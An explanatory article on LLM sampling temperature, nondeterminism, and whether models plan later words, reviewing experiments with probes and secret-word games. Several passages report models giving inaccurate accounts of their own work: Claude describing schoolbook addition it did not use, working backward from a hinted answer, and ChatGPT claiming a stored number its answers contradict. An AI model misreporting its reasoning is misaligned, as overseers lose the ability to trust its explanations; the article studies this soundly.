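Many questions have one right answer, so variety in the responses doesn't help the user. On GSM8K, post-training mainly made Olmo 3 more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. Every version solved at least 94% of the problems in one or more of its 16 attempts, but with a single greedy answer, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%.

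Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers alone to find out how much of the lost variety consisted of errors. Under 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, 38% on another, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote less varied code but produced more programs that were both valid and different in function, because more of their programs worked.

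Narrowing among correct answers still makes repeated sampling less useful. On a set of algebra problems, two versions of Olmo 3 were each right about 49% of the time, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the more varied version's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in fiction. A judging model preferred the post-trained versions' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but 16 of their stories were only as varied as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The chat model is therefore the better choice for a single story, but getting 16 different ones from it requires varying the request.

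## How to choose and test a temperature

Raising the temperature does little to restore the variety that post-training removes. For most chat models, the setting mainly affects how consistent the answers are and how often they become incoherent. The usual advice is a low temperature for facts and code and a high one for poems and brainstorming. Renze and Guven (2024) point out in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that the guides giving this advice rarely cite evidence. An operator can learn more from a small test on the prompts the model will receive.

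### Check that the setting has an effect

Several recent models no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and some values return an error. Reasoning is always on in these models, and developers control its depth with a separate effort setting. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting either, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. Sample code from TanStack, which makes programming libraries, sets a temperature of 0.3 on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it doesn't show what Google's servers do with that value.

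Some services accept the temperature setting but ignore it, without returning an error. This happens with Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In a comparison of temperatures there, any differences would be random, and one value could still look best by chance. A quick check is to request a short story 20 times at temperature 0. If the opening sentences vary widely, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

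People who run a downloadable model themselves have full control over the temperature, and the developer's recommended setting is the natural starting point. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed such recommendations in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, which lists the settings they used.

| Model family | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
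| gpt-oss | 1.0 | none |
| OLMo | 0.6 | top-p 0.95 |

La Rosa adds that the file supplied with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets the temperature to 0.6, and that Mistral suggests 0.15 for its chat models. So a temperature that suits one model may be a poor starting point for another.

### Define success and the number of answers

The operator should decide what counts as success before running anything. For a programming task, success might mean passing a set of tests, and for a customer-service assistant, it might mean giving a correct reply of under 100 words in the customer's language. It helps to record missing answers separately from wrong ones, because they usually have different causes.

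The best temperature also depends on how many answers the operator will use. If the user sees a single answer, the average success rate is what matters. If a program can check several attempts and keep one that works, what matters is the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@K. For a question that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

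$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Suppose half of an operator's questions are easy and half are hard. At T = 0.2 the model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. At T = 1 the figures are 70% and 10%. The table shows the average over both kinds.

| Attempts per question | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 81.7% | over 99.9% |

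The lower temperature is better for one attempt and the higher one for two or more. With ten attempts, the model solves almost every easy question at either temperature, so the difference in results comes from the hard ones.

The formula has to be applied to each question before averaging. Putting the average success rates of 45.5% and 40% into it gives 99.8% and 99.4% for ten attempts. Both figures are far too high, and they rank the temperatures in the wrong order.

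In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how four models' success rates changed with temperature on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. For some questions the peak was at temperature 0. The models never solved the others at 0, and their success rate on these rose with temperature and then fell.

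No fixed temperature was best for every number of attempts, K. Each one fell about 10% behind the best possible mixture of temperatures for at least some values of K. Orly and colleagues closed most of that gap by choosing a single temperature for each K, so an operator who can check ten attempts should compare temperatures by their pass@10.

Splitting the attempts between two temperatures often solves fewer questions than making them all at one temperature in between. Suppose one question is solved most often at T = 0.3 and another at T = 1.2, each with a success rate of 10% at its best temperature and almost zero at the other. With five attempts at each temperature, each question has a 41% chance of being solved. If both have a success rate of 6% at T = 0.7, making all ten attempts there raises that chance to 46%. In this simplified case, Orly and colleagues show that splitting is better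 only when the success rate at the intermediate temperature is less than about half the peak rate.

The test questions don't need to match the real ones closely in difficulty. When Orly and colleagues substantially changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the temperature they chose usually lost less than 10% of the achievable performance. Their method assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer. If programs are checked with a weak set of tests, making more attempts increases the chance that a faulty one passes.

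### Sweep temperatures with repeated samples

A reasonable sweep covers the recommended temperature, one or two values below it and one above, with the same prompts and truncation settings throughout. The operator should sample several answers to each prompt at each temperature. An average score of 60% could mean that the model always solves the same 60% of the questions, or that it solves every question 60% of the time. With five attempts per question, it would solve 60% of the questions at least once in the first case and about 99% in the second, so the operator should report how results vary within each question as well as the average.

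The average also needs a margin of error, and several answers to one question aren't independent evidence. Suppose a model gets 60% right on 50 questions with three answers to each. The standard error would be 4 points if all 150 answers were independent, but 6.9 points, the same as for 50 independent answers, if the model always succeeded or always failed on a given question. La Rosa accounts for this by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, and recalculating the result each time.

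The highest score in a sweep also tends to overstate how well that temperature performs. If five temperatures are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest of the five will be nearly 5 points too high on average. Testing the chosen temperature again on new prompts removes this bias.

La Rosa used such a sweep on thirteen downloadable chat models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, with their reasoning modes off. Each model answered 100 questions three times at each temperature, 50 from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows results for five of these models, including how many answers reached the length limit.

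| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | Cut off, T = 0.7 | Cut off, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B come from the same base model, so different post-training was enough to halve the loss. In all six fragile models, the additional failures were answers that ran to the length limit or never stated a choice, and the share of clearly stated wrong answers didn't rise.

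La Rosa used the first 50 MMLU-Pro questions, which were all about business because the set is sorted by subject. But on another 50 questions from all 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B did even worse, falling from 44.7% to 1.3%, while two of the less affected models lost 6 and 7 points. Smaller differences are less certain. Qwen2.5-7B lost a measured 7.3 points on the business questions, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 16.

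Truncation mostly helped where accuracy had already fallen. La Rosa tested it on six of the seven sturdier models, and no truncation rule raised accuracy by more than 3.3 points at T = 0.7 or T = 1. At T = 1.3, truncation added up to 9 points for the three of these models that had lost the most accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B gained much more. Averaged over several versions of the model stored at different precisions, min-p raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy at T = 1.3 from 7.0% to 39.5%, and top-nσ raised it to 48.8%. However, the same model scored 47.8% at T = 0.7 without truncation, so an operator who only wanted correct answers could have lowered the temperature instead.

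The more robust models also did much worse at higher temperatures. Gemma-3-12B scored 39 points lower at T = 1.5 than at T = 0.7. An operator can easily check whether a model is fragile, without knowing the right answers, by counting its cut-off and missing answers at two temperatures.

### Read the failures

The counts don't show why an answer failed, so someone has to read a sample of the failures at each temperature.

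At low temperatures, the problem to look for is looping, where the model repeats a sentence or paragraph until it reaches the length limit, as GPT-2 did with the name of the Mexican university. Raising the temperature somewhat may fix this.

At high temperatures, an answer often begins sensibly and then becomes incoherent, as Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the accounting problem did. The incoherent part mixes word fragments with unrelated names, pieces of code and sometimes other languages. A lower temperature or stricter truncation fixes this.

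An answer that reaches the length limit may also be coherent. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 answers without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Among Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off answers, all eight from T = 1.3 were nonsense, while all eight from T = 0.7 were sensible but unfinished reasoning. The right fix for the T = 0.7 answers was to raise the length limit and keep the temperature the same.

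A model can seem not to know an answer when it has only used the wrong format. The sample included 26 responses in which the grading program found no answer, but 15 of them contained a clear one in an unexpected form. For example, Qwen3-8B gave its choice as a bold letter J, but the program expected a letter in parentheses and marked it wrong. On GSM8K, the program made the opposite mistake of finding answers where there were none. When it couldn't find the expected final sentence, it took the last number in the text, so it recorded nonsense containing a number as a wrong calculation.

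### Factual questions, code and fiction

For factual questions, the choice between temperature 0 and 1 may hardly matter. Pan and colleagues tested recall with 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which is given as 26 or 27 August 1910. They counted recall as complete if the model gave every documented answer and no wrong ones. They ran four models at both temperatures with all other settings fixed, and complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points.

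For gpt-oss-120b, complete recall was 22.49% at temperature 0 and 22.67% at temperature 1, while more reasoning raised its score by 12.89 points. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which temperature changes how often the most likely option is picked but adds no knowledge. The averages could be similar even if the model answers some questions correctly at only one of the two temperatures, and the comparison doesn't cover temperatures above 1. The recommended setting is a sensible default for factual questions, and a lower one makes sense if different users should get the same answer.

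For code that goes straight to the user, the operator should compare single-attempt success at the recommended temperature and somewhat below it. If tests can check the code first, it makes sense to generate several programs and choose the temperature by pass@K.

The recommended temperature is again a reasonable starting point for a single story, and the operator can compare a few values by reading the stories they produce. To get many different stories, changing the request works better than raising the temperature.

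### Does temperature control creativity?

A higher temperature makes improbable words more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make writing more creative. People often call temperature the creativity setting, which is plausible because creative work has to be new. However, improbable words don't guarantee original ideas, and a story also has to make sense.

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested whether higher temperatures make stories more creative, using one model and one prompt. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and more strongly with incoherence. *LLM Discussion* (2024) reports a similar result for a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. As the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the wording became more varied but the creativity scores didn't improve, and from 1.6 upwards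 the model produced nonsense. In an early experiment with two models, *CreativityPrism* (2025) found that temperature had little influence on the scores for short stories, but higher temperatures slightly improved another measure, the Creativity Index.

Experiments that count ideas also find small effects. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, 990 ideas from GPT-4o fell into 22 categories at T = 1 and 23 at T = 1.5. At T = 2, the text was often too garbled to classify. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that changing the temperature of ten models did little to make their stories less alike. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues had six models play people from different cultures and answer a survey about emotions. Raising the temperature barely diversified the answers and didn't bring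 them closer to those of real people.

Training can increase variety much more than raising the temperature can. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B with one trained to write more varied stories. The specially trained version was more varied at T = 0.8 than the ordinary one at T = 1.2.

Most of these results come from post-trained models, and they are consistent with the idea that post-training makes many different openings lead to much the same story. The effect could be larger in a base model. Temperature does matter when someone sends the same request ten times to get ten different ideas, because at temperature 0 the replies will be nearly the same. But temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and a creative result depends much more on the model and the request.

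### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Identical requests to the same service can get different replies even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy and involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences to rounding in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 would round back to 1000, and adding another 4 would again give 1000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

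Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel hardware isn't the main cause of differences between runs. Many engineers had blamed it because they thought the order of additions depends on which processor finishes first. But generating text doesn't normally use the operations in which finishing order matters, and the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time on the same hardware.

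The cause is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, so one user's logits can change slightly depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

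A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the results of the lab's experiment. In 1,000 runs at temperature 0, the model produced 80 different replies. The lab then changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change slowed the model down, and a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

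The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, soon added a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the original version. Users can also make outputs repeatable at temperatures above 0 by giving each request a seed, a number that fixes the random draws.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics processors can also change the output of greedy decoding. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small difference early on can alter a long chain of reasoning and sometimes the final answer. An operator who needs exact repeats must therefore keep the batch size, hardware, software and temperature the same. Customers of a hosted service usually can't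 do that, so they should save any output they may need again.

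## What counts as planning ahead, and what outputs alone can show

Temperature changes which token the program draws, but the hidden states used to compute the token probabilities may already contain information about later words. People call this planning, a term they use for at least four different claims. Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that most earlier studies had evidence only for the weaker claims.

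### Four claims about a later word

Suppose a model writes "She works as an accountant", and someone says it had "accountant" in mind before it wrote "an". The table lists what that claim could mean, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says about "accountant" | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The words "She works as" and the text before them make it possible to guess the word | Guesses that beat chance |
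| Represented | The hidden states at "as" contain information about the word | A probe that reads the word from them |
| Forward planning | That information causes the model to write the word later | Changing the hidden states changes the word |
| Backward planning | The same information causes the model to write "an" first | Changing the hidden states also changes the article |

Hanna and Ameisen use a counterexample to show that a model's output can be predictable without planning. If a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, anyone can predict that the tenth number will be 18, and a probe could probably predict it from the hidden states too. But the model needs no plan, because it only has to add 2 to the last number each time.

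Hidden states can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether proposed answers to planning puzzles were valid. The models were right 50% of the time on average, while a probe that read their hidden states was right 66% of the time. The probe had been trained for this task, so it may have combined information that the models' own layers never bring together.

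Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. Forward planning requires a representation that causes the model to write a word at least two tokens ahead, which excludes ordinary next-token choice. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing it. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. A test of backward planning therefore needs a sentence in which the earlier words depend on the later one, as "an" depends on "accountant".

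*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little differently. It defines forward planning as merely forming a representation of a later word, and calls the planning successful if the representation helps cause that word and the words in between make it more likely. Results from the two papers may therefore support different claims.

### Explicit plans, implicit plans and hidden drafts

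Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if the model writes it out and implicit if it exists only in hidden states. Reasoning that a service hides from the user is still explicit, because the model wrote it as tokens. An explicit plan is easy to find, but the model may not follow it. To check, a tester can edit the written plan, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes to match. Evidence for an implicit plan has to come from changing the hidden states.

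If a model had a complete hidden draft, its hidden states would specify every word of the reply, in order, before it wrote the first one. To show that such a draft exists, an experimenter would need to read the whole reply from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, then show that changing one drafted word changes that word in the output. Finding a single later word in the hidden states, such as a rhyme, doesn't show that the model has drafted the whole reply.

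Outputs alone can provide evidence that a model doesn't draft its whole reply before it starts writing. The model computes the same hidden states each time it reads the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. If those states fixed every word of the reply, the model would write the same reply every time. At temperature 1 most models don't, so their hidden states can't have fixed one full text in advance. Those states could still represent several possible drafts, or the model could form a draft after the first few tokens have set the reply's direction.

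*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In a task where two models generated random samples, their hidden states predicted the next few tokens, but the predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead. The predictions improved as a model generated more output, until the hidden states explained nearly 80% of the variance in later tokens for one model and almost all of it for the other. The paper interprets this as a model following its plan increasingly closely. But a model that was only continuing a pattern in its own text, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, could show the same improvement.

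### The case for improvisation

A model that never looked past the next word could still write text that seems planned. English usually offers many ways to finish a sentence, so a writer who chooses each word only to suit the words so far will rarely get stuck. In a poem, such a writer could compose most of a line without considering the rhyme, then look for a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to work this way when they began to study how it writes rhymes.

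Random sampling also makes detailed plans hard to follow exactly. If each token of a planned 20-token line has a probability of 0.9, the model writes exactly that line only 12% of the time. A flexible plan that the model adjusts after each sampled token may work better.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, make a more general argument. They say that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing "principled reasoning" on its own. Their example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. Some cases take far longer to settle than others, and for some that have the answer "no", a search for a proof may never end. Yet a model that answers with a single "yes" or "no" takes no longer over a hard case than an easy one. (The time per token does grow somewhat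 with the length of the context, because attention has more positions to cover, but the number of layers stays the same.)

Written reasoning relaxes this limit by adding tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, a transformer can solve few extra problems. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer gains a clear new ability, under standard assumptions. With a polynomial number of steps and a slightly generalised design, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

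Test results also supported Kambhampati and colleagues in 2024, when only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, but those results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or routing trucks, and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. But Gemini wrote up to 65,536 tokens of reasoning per task, so its success shows that models can plan explicitly, which doesn't contradict an argument about how much they can do within one token.

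Models can also improve within that limit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Maar and colleagues answer the constant-time argument by saying that a simple plan may need little computation. People also have limited planning abilities, yet they plan ahead when they speak, and fairly simple programs could write rhyming verse before today's chat models existed. The theorem example depends on problems that can become harder without limit, while choosing "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" is a small task that a few layers might easily handle. The constant-time argument is therefore good evidence against long, intricate plans in hidden states, but not against a plan for one word.

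### The secret-word test

Some tests of planning don't require access to a model's hidden states. The tester asks the model to think of a word without saying it, waits until it claims to have one, and then checks whether the "choice" stays the same.

The idea goes back to a game of twenty questions described in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The player gives up and asks the model what object it was thinking of, and the model names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start. Shanahan et al. note an exception for systems where the model can record the object in hidden notes, or in coded form in the visible conversation.

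Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this into an experiment in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model hosted Hangman, and after four turns a program copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked for the secret word. In the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates all fitted the letters so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes only to that word. The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games.

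| Model | Visible chat only | Hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

A host that answered each of the five questions at random, with a 20% chance of saying yes, would pass 8% of the time, so the models did about as well as chance when they had only the visible chat. They did far better when they could write the word down privately. Anyone who runs this test therefore needs to know whether the service keeps the model's reasoning between turns. If it does, a stable answer may come from a written note and not be evidence of implicit planning.

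Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model limited to the visible chat can't answer consistently about a secret word while the chat leaves more than one word possible. If two words both fit the conversation, the model gives the same distribution of replies whichever one is the secret, so it can't be right for both. The proof applies only when the secret could have been either word, so it doesn't rule out a model that always arrives at the same word from the same opening. Such a model could recompute the word at every turn or read it from the cached hidden states.

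Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested numbers instead of words. Each conversation included a statement that the model had thought of a number from 1 to 10, followed by a yes-or-no question about one number. They repeated each of the ten questions 200 times in separate conversations. If a model had one number in mind and answered honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, so these models almost always answered no.

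But a total near 1 doesn't show that a model had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but it answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Every trial began with the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so a fixed choice would have produced yes every time for one number and never for the others. The same model's total was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.005 for 1 to 40.

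Contradictions within a single conversation are weaker evidence that a model has no stored choice. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing an object it had supposedly chosen with other objects, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When the program named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of these failures must therefore have had some cause other than the lack of a stored choice.

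Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked the model's supposed choice through a whole game. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which of ten candidates it had selected, so the question never affected the real game. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and 23% when they were things such as animals. For every model tested, nearly every game contained at least one change. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, so random draws don't explain the changes. The answer depended on the questions the other player had asked since the supposed choice.

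*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports the most recent test, five spoken games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can check after each answer which ones still fit.

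ChatGPT said it had picked a number in all five games, but in each game, starting between the fourth and seventh turns, no number fitted all its answers. In one game, its first six answers were consistent only with 73685, but when the program guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT having stored a number.

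### Why a changing answer doesn't rule out weighted options

Suppose a model says it has thought of an animal, and a tester generates the reply naming the animal 100 times from the same conversation. The model names an elephant 60 times, a lion 30 times and a penguin 10 times. All 100 replies started from the same hidden states, so those states determined probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three animals, but can't have determined which one the model would name.

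The hidden states may have represented all three animals before the tester asked, the elephant most strongly, or the model may have worked out the three candidates only when the question arrived. The replies would be the same either way. If the animals were represented in advance, and strengthening the lion's representation made the model name it more often, that would count as forward planning even though the model had never settled on one animal. Lindsey and colleagues found options of this kind, including the rhyme words "rabbit" and "habit", active before a model wrote a line of verse.

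A host can even play perfectly without choosing a secret number in advance. Suppose there are three equally likely numbers and the player asks about each in turn. A host with a fixed number says no to the first question two-thirds of the time and, after a no, says no to the second half the time. A host that decides as it goes can answer with the same probabilities, and each number still ends up as the secret in a third of games. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated both kinds of host for Bulls-and-Cows, and players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against each.

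A stable answer doesn't prove that the model chose it in advance, either. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of Huang and colleagues' trials. People asked to pick a number also favour 7, so the model could have picked it afresh each time it was asked. At temperature 0, regenerating a reply gives the same word almost every time, whether or not the model represented that word beforehand. A tester should therefore resample at a temperature high enough for the replies to differ.

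Huang and colleagues conclude that the basic design of language models makes them solve problems only as they arise and prevents them from holding a hidden choice. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that training matters too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten candidates close to those at the start of the game, and the share of turns on which its choice changed fell from 37% to 14%. But its choice still changed at least once in 95% of games, and its yes-or-no answers still contained contradictions.

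The secret-word test is also harder than the planning people usually mean when they discuss poems or sentences. The model has to keep its choice over several turns without the choice affecting the text, whereas a planned rhyme can influence the next word. So a model could fail the test every time and still plan the end of a line.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

When a user asks a model whether it planned a word, the answer is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the word.

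Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the computation again in that conversation and found the same two paths.

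Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. The same could easily happen with planning. Many writers describe choosing a rhyme first and building the line around it, so a model could produce that description whether or not it had planned the line that way. It could equally produce a denial, because many people have written that language models only predict the next word.

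A model's written steps can be misleading in the same way. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to write its steps. Maar and colleagues treat similar findings as evidence of planning, since the answer shapes the words that come before it. But the hint was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to come up with the target itself. Researchers need to look at the hidden states to show that a model chose its own target and that the target shaped the words leading up to it.

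## How to test whether hidden states contain later words

The usual test is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one hidden state what the model will write later. If the probe predicts well on new text, that suggests the hidden states contain information about later words. But a probe can also do well for other reasons, such as one word being very common, so much of the work goes into controlling for them.

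### Training the probe

An experimenter first runs the model on many texts, saves the hidden states, and labels each one with the token k places later. A test of planning starts at k = 2, since k = 1 is ordinary next-token prediction. The texts should be the model's own output. If a person wrote them, the labels are that person's words, and a probe that predicts them correctly shows only that the model predicts human writing well.

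A simple probe multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights to get a score for each candidate token, then applies the softmax. The experimenter trains these weights with the same loss as in pretraining and keeps the model's parameters fixed. For gpt-oss-120b, a table covering the whole vocabulary would hold 579 million weights, and training them well would take a very large number of examples. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead reuse the model's output table and train only a small adapter in front of it, which compresses each hidden state to 256 numbers and expands it again. At gpt-oss-120b's width, such an adapter would need about 1.5 million weights. Other experimenters test for something easier to predict, such as what kind of event comes next in a story.

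Information about later words can be in any layer, so experimenters usually train a probe for each one. The best layer's score is partly luck, so they should check it on texts they didn't use to choose the layer.

### Controls

A probe with 4,096 weights can usually match 69 training labels exactly, even if the labels are random numbers, so only its score on other texts shows whether it has learned anything general. Those texts should be whole new documents, because two positions in one story share characters, setting and vocabulary. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) split 500 stories from each model into 300 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test.

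One control measures how accurate a probe could be from word frequencies alone. If 5% of all tokens are commas, a probe that always guesses a comma is right 5% of the time. A stricter control also uses the current token. After "United", the token two places later is often "of", and a probe could learn many such pairs by reading only the current token from the hidden state.

After "The nurse hurried back to the", anyone can guess from the text alone that a hospital word is coming. The experimenter therefore trains a second predictor on the same text, without the model's hidden states, and compares it with the predictor that uses them.

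The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain information about later words that the text lacks. A perfect text-only predictor could recompute the hidden states and do at least as well as any probe. When a probe beats a real text-only predictor, the hidden states hold the information in a form that is easier to extract. A weak text-only predictor will make the difference look large.

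A probe can pass all these controls even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. For example, a model writing a recipe may represent that the text is a recipe to help it choose the next word. Being in a recipe also makes "oven" more likely twenty words later, so a probe could predict "oven" even if the model has no representation of that word. Showing that the model uses the information requires intervening on the hidden state.

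### The first studies

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to recover tokens at least two places ahead from single hidden states in GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, the recovered tokens matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time. This average includes easy cases, such as the rest of a name or a stock phrase. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* summarizes this and later work, noting that later tokens are easiest to read in early and middle layers, and the next token in the last.

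Dong, Zhou and colleagues studied whole replies rather than individual tokens in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). According to Jung and colleagues, hidden states from the prompt predicted the reply's length, the number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a reply can be predictable without being planned. They give the example of a model that counts in twos. Similarly, a request for a proof will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a probe can learn to predict this difference in length from any representation of the request.

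### Mutual information instead of a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to probes because a trained probe may do part of the work itself. They measure mutual information instead, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose A and B each take two equally common values. Their mutual information is ln 2 (0.69) if they always match, 0.19 if they match 80% of the time, and 0 if they are independent.

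Nearly every hidden state is unique, so nobody can count how often two exact states occur together. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train a network to replace a group of hidden states with one code from a fixed list, chosen so that a second network can roughly rebuild the originals. One code summarises the prompt's hidden states from every layer except the last. Another summarises the last layer's hidden state just before a later token. They calculate the mutual information from how often the codes occur together.

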